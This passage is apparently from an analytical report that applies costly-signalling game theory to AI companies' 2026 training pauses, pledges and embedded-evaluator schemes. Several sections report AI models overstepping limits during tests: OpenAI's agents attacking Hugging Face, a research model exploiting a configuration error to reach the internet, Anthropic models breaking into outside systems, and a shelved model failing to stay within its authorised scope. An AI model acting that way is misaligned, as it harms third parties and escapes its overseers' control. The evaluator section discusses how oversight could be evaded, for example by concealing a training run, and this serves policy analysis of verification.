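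Quek's example of a reducible cost is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce its losses if war comes. Similarly, a company that invests in interpretable models, whose internal workings people can more easily understand, will get some of its investment back through easier inspections if it intends to inspect the models carefully. It will get back less if it intends to rush them out, but this may still be a good deal, since customers might also pay more for a model they can understand.

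Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Altman and Quek (2024) concluded that states often have reasons for costly actions other than wasting money to prove a point, such as improving the military balance or paying early towards a later expense. Companies may have such reasons too, so before A treats B's new safety laboratory as a signal, it should ask whether B would have built the laboratory anyway.

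Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each mechanism. All four improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did better than a free statement when they were low. The experiments measured what receivers believe, and receivers can be wrong about who is sincere.

### When receivers misread the signal

It is hard to tell from real crises whether costly signals work, because governments always have other information about each other. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) isolates the effect with three controlled experiments on sunk costs in a deterrence setting. Senders who were randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, so the payment did carry information about their resolve. But receivers did not give way as the senders expected, so the theory described senders' behavior better than receivers'.

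This gap can stop a sincere rival from sending a good signal. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10 to a sincere B, and the separating signal cost it 5. If B expects A to believe the signal only 40 per cent of the time, the signal is worth 4 on average, which is less than it costs, so B won't send it. A then sees no signal and becomes more suspicious, even though B is sincere.

Receivers may also react more strongly to hostile signals than to conciliatory ones. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Officials and AI executives may judge differently, but if they share this bias, a company will lose more trust by starting one suspicious training run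 than it can gain by cancelling several.

There is some evidence of the opposite error too. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) tested promises that took the sender different amounts of effort to make. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not believe that these promises were more reliable. The separating condition would predict the lack of difference between senders if the effort was about as tiresome for dishonest people as for honest ones. A company in A's position could make the same mistake by trusting B because of how much trouble B had taken.

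### Building trust in steps

Rivals that don't trust each other enough for a large agreement could start with a smaller one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this process, most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, two players meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is trustworthy. Each player's choice in the first meeting helps the other decide whether to cooperate in the second, and how much that choice reveals depends on the stakes of the first meeting.

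The model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses simple payoffs. Two sincere players get 2 each if both cooperate, but a sincere player that cheats a cooperator gets only 1. An insincere player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from cheating a cooperator. Either type gets −1 if it cooperates and the other player cheats, and 0 if neither cooperates.

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere. Let a be the ratio of first-round to second-round stakes, and suppose for now that only sincere players cooperate in the first round.

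- A sincere player that cooperates gets 2a a third of the time and −a the rest of the time, which averages 0. It also has a one-in-three chance of getting 2 in the second round, worth 2/3. If it cheats in the first round, it gets a/3 and then nothing. It should cooperate if a is no more than 2.
- An insincere player that cheats at once gets 2a/3 and then nothing. If it pretends to be sincere, it gets −a/3 on average in the first round, and then an average of 2/3 from cheating players that trust it. It should cheat at once if a is at least 2/3.

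The types therefore separate when the first-round stakes are between two thirds of and twice the second-round stakes. If the first-round stakes are too small, an insincere player will pass up the chance to cheat now so that it can cheat later. If they are too large, even a sincere player won't risk cooperating. A one-week pause between two AI developers might fail to separate the types because an insincere developer could easily comply, while a one-year pause might fail because neither side would risk it.

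Kydd concluded that a suitable range of stakes exists however little the players trust each other at first. Sincere and insincere players lose the same amount when cheated, but only an insincere player gives up something it wants by not cheating. But the range can be very narrow. If each player thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the other was sincere, the first-round stakes would have to be between 20 and 25 per cent of those in the second round. Real companies would struggle to set stakes this precisely, since they can't measure each other's payoffs.

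Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral military cuts fit this model fairly well. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The cuts were informative because a Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have badly needed those tanks. A leader who wanted only security could spare them more easily, because the country would still have a huge army and its nuclear weapons.

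The cuts did not completely separate a sincere leader from an insincere one, because the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and a leader who hoped to resume the contest later might also have wanted to save money. Western governments had good reason to become more trusting, but also to wait for more evidence.

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as the model predicts by running it as a laboratory game with 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired participants at random and told each one their own type, but only the probability that the other player was sincere, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. Between rounds, participants guessed each other's types and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

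Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. Fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals came from sincere players at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Participants noticed this and trusted the riskier signals more. Pairs of sincere players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes in the first round were intermediate.

Two sincere players still failed to cooperate much of the time. Across all levels of initial trust, Yoder and Haynes found that both cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per cent of the time, even at the best stakes. Under high initial trust, the figure peaked at 54 per cent. Low initial trust made cooperation much rarer, although Kydd had argued that the right stakes could overcome it.

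Excessive suspicion seems to explain part of this failure. Sincere players defected in the first round 43 per cent of the time when cooperating was the rational choice. In one high-trust condition, they could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating and 65 cents by defecting. In conditions where the first round should have separated the types, sincere players who had defected guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. The players were students playing for a dollar, and experienced negotiators, such as heads of government or AI executives, might do better. But the experiment was designed to favour cooperation, with known probabilities and clear payoffs that rivals in AI development would not have.

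### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Much of the theory of costly signals comes from the study of threats, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. A rival promising restraint wants to show the opposite. Yoder argues that this is systematically harder because of changes in power, the costs to honest senders and ambiguity about motives.

A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, China largely cooperated with American-led institutions. Some observers noted that even a hostile China would have done this, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking the United States. A rising state's threats are more reliable evidence of its future behavior, because a state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger.

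AI developers will often be in the position of a rising state, as B would be if it paused while waiting for new chips. Gorbachev had an easier task because the Soviet Union was in decline. Yoder notes that other states worry less about a declining power's future intentions, since they will become less vulnerable to it over time.

A sincere state also tends to give up more when it reassures a rival than when it threatens one. A leader who publicly threatens war and means it loses nothing by committing himself, because he never intends to back down. Even the weapons he buys to support the threat will be useful if war comes. But a peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to every country, including those outside the agreement. Similarly, if A pauses to reassure B, it may also fall behind C. This added risk can stop a sincere A from sending the signal.

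Tying hands is less reliable for reassurance too. A public often punishes a leader for backing down from a threat, but it has less reason to punish one who breaks a generous promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the domestic penalties for breaking assurances were weaker than those for abandoning threats, or absent. Investors may well react the same way if a company profits by breaking a promise to a competitor. Allies could punish a broken promise, but only if they disapprove of it and can manage without the partner that broke it.

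Intentions remain difficult to infer because the same act can have several motives. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, military power or control of trade routes. The United States has much more reason to worry about the last two, so if China had those aims, it would have a reason to emphasise the others. A state making a threat has the opposite incentive, to reveal which issues it cares about most, because it wants concessions on them. During the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. If B cites trade secrets when it refuses to admit inspectors, its motives are as ambiguous as China's.

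Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. The receiver can improve it by hedging, so that an insincere rival has less to gain from pretending. Suppose A keeps enough chips in reserve that an insincere B would gain only 12 from being believed, instead of 30, while a sincere B would still gain 8. A signal that costs the insincere B 15 and the sincere B 5 would now separate them, although it would have failed before. The receiver can also relax some of the constraints on a rising rival and see how it behaves. This makes the rival's good behaviour more informative, but the receiver should try it only where it can tolerate being wrong.

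### When power or leaders change

Power shifts and type shifts, the two obstacles Patell and Guest identified, are especially serious for costly signals. In their formal model, a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a rival must decide whether to attack first. The rival doesn't know whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model.

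1. The leading state chooses whether to send a costly signal of restraint.
2. The rival observes this and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side 10.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth 20 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival 100.

Using the values from the start of this section, being believed is worth 10 to a restrained state, because it avoids the war, and 30 to an aggressive one, which avoids the war and then gains 20 from domination. As before, a sunk cost fails to separate them, because an aggressive state would accept a cost of up to 30, but a restrained state would rather fight than accept more than 10. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs never separate the types in their model, and they reach the same conclusion about installment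 costs.

Tying hands works differently. If the leading state arranges to suffer a penalty of 25 for exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive state would refrain, because it would lose 25 to gain 20. Both types will send this signal and keep their word, so the rival still can't tell which type it is facing but no longer needs to. Reducible costs can have the same effect if the state gets enough of its money back by showing restraint.

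Signals of this kind can also reveal the leading state's type in one special case, when an aggressive state would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that others will soon catch up. Mostly, though, the mechanisms that work in the model change the leading state's incentives without revealing what it wants.

The power shift problem is that the penalty has to exceed the gain from exploitation, and a decisive advantage could be worth far more than 20. Ordinary penalties might also weaken just when the rival needs them. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefits. Other countries may have little leverage over a state that no longer depends on them. If AI brings massive economic growth, forfeiting a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial. Patell and Guest think some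 reputational penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but they doubt this would be enough.

Kydd's conclusion that a step-by-step approach always offers a suitable test also depends on the later prize not being too large. Suppose everything in his model stays the same except that an insincere player can gain 9 from cheating in the second round, instead of 2. With initial trust at one third, that player will pretend to be sincere whenever the first-round stakes are less than three times the original second-round stakes. A sincere player still won't risk more than twice those stakes, so no test separates them.

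Even if the rival judges today's leaders correctly, a restrained state may still become aggressive before it gains its advantage. Let p be the probability of this type shift. The rival expects to lose 100p if it waits and 10 if it attacks now, so it should wait only if p is no more than 10 per cent. In general, the limit is the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited, so a rival that fears for its survival will tolerate very little risk. Continued diplomacy may help by giving the rival regular evidence about whether the leaders' aims have changed.

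Patell and Guest use this calculation to show that a type shift can undermine even a promise backed by tied hands, though whether it does depends on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 25 would also restrain new leaders who valued domination at 20, but not leaders who valued it at 40 or found a way to cancel the penalty. A rival therefore needs to consider both how likely the present government is to be replaced and how ambitious its successor might be.

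Patell and Guest think that if a rival is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, making US restraint credible would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. A foreclosure guarantee, which would make exploiting that advantage very hard or impossible, could in principle reassure the rival completely. They expect rivals to be less certain in practice, so partial reassurance may be enough.

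With the invented numbers, uncertainty about a decisive advantage makes a large difference to the risk. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then exploit it. The risk is 7.5 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent limit, so the rival should wait. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint has to last only until then. But if new evidence convinced the rival that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the risk would rise to 30 per cent, even if the rival's opinion of American intentions had not changed.

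## What the pauses and pledges of 2026 show about intentions

In the second half of 2026, American AI companies paused training, held back models and called for a slower race. A rival can test the sincerity of each act by asking whether a developer that hoped to exploit its rivals' restraint would have done the same.

The easiest case is "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition from AI company employees to the US government. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anyone could confirm the endorsements, but neither company gave anything up by making them. An insincere developer would also have been willing to endorse the letter, because it would gain from any rule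 that held its rivals back and could argue about the details later.

OpenAI did not have to change its position. In June it had already argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The AI Daily Brief listed the objections to the letter, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. The signatories answered that competition kept any company from stopping alone. An insincere developer would give the same answer as a sincere one that didn't trust its rivals.

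### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI's first pauses followed the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

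OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the inference being monitored. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders could not verify them.

An insincere developer would probably have paused too. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has to worry about lawsuits and losing customers, and it can't exploit a lead with models it can't control. OpenAI also made the end of the pause depend on the state of its own safeguards, without asking or promising its rivals anything.

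A pause after such an accident should make a rival only a little more confident that OpenAI is sincere. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of sincere developers and 60 per cent of insincere ones would pause. A rival that was 40 per cent confident of OpenAI's sincerity before the pause should then be about 47 per cent confident.

The pause is still some evidence of sincerity towards rivals. In the game described earlier, the sincere player prefers mutual restraint because it fears what a race will produce, and a company frightened by its own models has more reason for that fear. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". But better containment might relieve the fear and leave the company as eager to race as before.

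Anthropic's August pauses have a similar explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Fortune described two companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. That competition would give either type of developer a reason to publicise a pause.

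OpenAI's second pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, the company paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The pause matters to a rival because it limited what OpenAI's own researchers could do, as well as what its customers could buy. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

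OpenAI announced the restart in a post on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Restarting broke no promise, since OpenAI had never told a rival it would stay paused. But a competitor that had stopped training in response and was relying on OpenAI's announcements could have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

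In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the release, but a model that exceeds its instructions is risky to sell, so an insincere developer might also have withheld it. More importantly for a rival, a company can keep using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so shelving a product may protect the public without slowing the race.

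### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei's essay of 12 September was different because he addressed it to the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would be a pacing agreement, and Amodei thought some forms of it would need government support.
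3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic, and evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. They could make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, which would give an insincere developer reason to fear them. How much reason depends on what the evaluators can see and publish. By December, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

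Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This phrase doesn't help distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one. A critic could take it as an admission that Anthropic wanted to give up nothing, but a sincere company that feared being overtaken would also look for a slowdown that preserved its relative position.

The essay offered much less reassurance to Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei combined international coordination with restrictions on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage. A Chinese developer might reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted a joint slowdown that preserved their lead.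 Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. President Trump rejected the slowdown for nearly the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Agreeing in principle did not require either of them to give anything up. Altman's promise about evaluators was more useful because outsiders could later check whether he had kept it.

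Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This gave rivals reason to be wary, because a developer could fully follow Musk's version of restraint and still build up a lead in private.

Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His reply may be the most informative of the four, because a developer hoping to exploit a pause would want its rivals to expect cooperation, and Zuckerberg gave them a reason not to. He may have had other motives, such as pleasing investors or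 a president who opposed a slowdown, but a rival would be rash to count on Meta joining a pause.

### Anthropic's delay without an accident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it.

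This should carry more weight than a pause forced by an accident, but an insincere developer might still have had reasons to wait. One purpose of the delay was to protect the new model's weights, and a company that wanted to exploit its lead would be especially keen to prevent their theft. Anthropic also moved staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company was introducing new computing infrastructure designed to prevent theft, so a sceptic might wonder whether pretraining would have started in November anyway.

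Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes the best evidence that the delay was real: in a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining for "more than a month". Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the filing helps to establish that Anthropic moved the date, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders wanted from their rivals.

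A confirmed delay can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than a claimed one. Suppose a rival is 40 per cent confident that a developer is sincere, and that 30 per cent of sincere developers and 10 per cent of insincere ones would delay pretraining without an accident. Confirmation of the delay should then raise the rival's confidence to 67 per cent. If nobody could check, more insincere developers would falsely claim a delay. If that brought the share of insincere developers announcing one to 25 per cent, an announcement should raise the rival's confidence only to about 44 per cent. A rival that has the prospectus but no access to the training schedule should end up somewhere in between.

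Amodei also promised that once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. This rule addresses the weakness in withholding products, because it limits the use of a new model inside the company. But Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the model. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work.

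Amodei wanted Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of models led to an uncontrollable one, a 14-day wait after each would add up to only 84 days. He objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors had to do the same. This is a serious criticism of the offer's adequacy but weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere developer that feared being overtaken might also do a little alone and ask for a law to cover the rest.

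| Act in 2026 | What the company gave up | What an outsider could confirm | Would an insincere developer have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the July letter | Nothing | The endorsement | Yes |
| OpenAI's July and August pauses | Weeks of some training and research | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Probably, after such an accident |
| Anthropic's August pauses | Weeks of some training and evaluations | Little beyond Anthropic's account | Probably, after its own incidents |
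| Promising to admit evaluators (September) | Some secrecy | Whether evaluators arrived | Perhaps, if it could limit their access |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October | 11 days of frontier training and internal use | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Probably, but perhaps a narrower one |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales from an October release | That no release followed | Probably, since it could still use the model |
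| Anthropic's pretraining delay (November to January) | At least six weeks | A statement in its prospectus | Less likely, unless it needed the time for security |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (announced in November) | Two weeks of capability research with each new model | Nothing yet | It could easily claim to |

### Real costs or an incumbent's advantage

People who believe the companies can point to a growing list of sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei claimed that his company had repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which he said had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. By the end of November it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei conceded that these decisions had caused "costly delays",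 according to TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, which an insincere company might have tried to conceal. Amodei had already called for regulation before the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had less of a position to protect. A pretence seems less likely because it would have had to last for years and would have been expensive.

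Critics reply that the leading companies would benefit from almost everything they propose. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument most fully. Frontier companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, it argues, so a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear of being overtaken. Regulation would then keep out newcomers that couldn't afford to comply. The magazine suggests that growing losses may help explain why OpenAI postponed its listing. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, had already accused Anthropic's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", according to To Vima.

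The magazine's most interesting argument is a comparison with American railway cartels, which once lobbied for published rates because these exposed members who secretly offered discounts. The magazine argues that Amodei's evaluators would similarly stop AI companies from cheating on a cartel. This could be true even if the evaluators did excellent safety work, since the records that expose a breach of a safety agreement could also expose a breach of an agreement to compete less.

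Critics can make a simpler case from Anthropic's own listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed on 19 November and published the second essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches noticed that the company had described the same delay as a risk to investors before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards. Its shares rose 7 or 8 per cent on the day of the essay, so investors apparently didn't see the delay as a great loss, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

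The critics' argument about newcomers doesn't apply to most start-ups, because Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier. But as Tech Trenches points out, a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with far less money.

The public has good reason to care which account is right, but a rival only needs to know whether the company would exploit the rival's restraint. Suppose B wants a pause only to save money and keep out newcomers. It still prefers mutual restraint to a race, so it could count as a sincere player in the earlier game. A might be able to rely on B even though B lied about its concern for humanity. The railway example also shows how this could go wrong. Each cartel member liked high prices but could gain by secretly undercutting the others, just as B could gain by secretly training while A stopped.

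Conversely, a developer could sincerely fear AI and still be a dangerous partner. If B believed it was much more careful than A, it might think the world would be safer if it broke the agreement and won. Evidence that B cares about safety doesn't rule this out.

### Observations that would tell the readings apart

If a company kept to an unforced delay while a rival overtook it, commercial advantage would be an unlikely motive. Anthropic may already be facing this test. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google's own report of one coding index doesn't show that it has overtaken Anthropic overall. But if Google did pull ahead and Anthropic extended its delay beyond January, a rival should become noticeably more confident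 in Anthropic.

Anthropic's past statements would make an extension more surprising, and so more informative. Its safety policy does not commit it to delaying alone if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Kaplan as saying, when the company rewrote that policy in February, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rival would learn little if Anthropic restarted on time, because the security work might be finished, or a sincere Anthropic might have decided that it could not keep waiting alone.

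A rival could also compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private. Tech Trenches recounts that in October the press obtained a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that provision, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that federal law should mostly be a floor that states could exceed. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted weaker rules until the draft leaked. The first explanation would be more plausible if its next private draft matched the essay.

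Companies could provide better evidence of their intentions with modest sacrifices. Anthropic could let an evaluator record when pretraining starts and which jobs use a new model during the 14-day wait. It could also support a rule that would burden it more than its competitors, such as a longer waiting period for whichever company was ahead. A company interested only in protecting its position would have little reason to support such a rule.

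The most direct evidence of a company's intentions would be how it behaves when a rival slows down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google kept releasing models during Anthropic's delay. Neither company had promised to wait, and Anthropic could hardly have planned its launch around a pause that had just begun. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence that they would break a promise, but a developer that slows down alone should not expect its rivals to follow.

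## Checking a rival company through evaluators working inside it

Outsiders could confirm little about the pauses of 2026 because the relevant records stayed inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could read those records. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit such evaluators, and by late November each had announced arrangements with several organisations.

An evaluator inside B helps A only if it would find a breach and A would hear about it in time. In the earlier game, q was the probability that A misses a breach until it is too late, and A had to be at least 5q / (1 + 5q) confident that B would keep its promise. Suppose an evaluator would find 90 per cent of breaches and could tell A about 90 per cent of those in time. Then q is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and A needs about 49 per cent confidence instead of the 83 per cent it needs with no monitoring. If the evaluator found just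 as many breaches but B could keep half of the findings from reaching A, q would be 0.55 and A would need about 73 per cent. B can influence both the share of breaches found and the share reported to A when it negotiates the evaluator's contract.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which makes experts worry about the evaluators' independence. An insincere B could pick whoever seemed least likely to find anything, or end the arrangement after a harsh report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. However, the regulator chooses those inspectors, and the bank can't remove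 them.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, appears to fall short of this standard. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but a rival would know that a harsh report could cost Accenture its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee.

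The nonprofit METR has less money at stake. It took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic's pace of development, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It still depends on AI companies for access, which donors cannot provide.

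METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that Anthropic's own evidence did not support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A rival can learn more about an evaluator's independence from a review like this than from a statement about who pays the evaluator.

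OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in 2025, though some declined the money. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment, but that OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The interpretability company Goodfire looks more like a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

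A and B could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a list of acceptable evaluators before either signs the pacing agreement. A would then choose which of them works inside B, and B would choose which works inside A. Both could pay into a common fund. B might still reject an individual on security grounds, but it could not replace an organisation whose findings it disliked.

### What the evaluator may see

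METR has the widest access of any evaluator at either company. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The lack of access to the architecture would matter for a pacing agreement, since a company can speed up by finding a better one.

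OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, plus selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI limits the team's access to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR will first study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run.

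These limits may be sensible for studying how a model behaves, but they would be a serious weakness in a pacing agreement. An insincere B would leave its secret run off the list, and an evaluator who knew everything about B's largest declared run could still be unaware of it. METR's access at Anthropic makes hiding a run harder, since someone who uses the company's internal systems every day might come across a scheduling record or an unfamiliar model name.

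B could also wait until the evaluators left before cheating. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the company would know when it ends. Evaluators checking a six-month pause need to stay for all six months.

Full access to the records does not guarantee that evaluators will read them properly. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their three researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A rival should therefore ask how many people an evaluator will send and for how long, as well as which files they can open.

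If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. A rival would then know about the refusal, but might not be able to tell the reason for it. OpenAI has reserved the right to withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't easily tell which reason applies to something it hasn't seen. An agreement could let someone both sides trust inspect the disputed material and rule on the refusal.

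### Whom the evaluator may question

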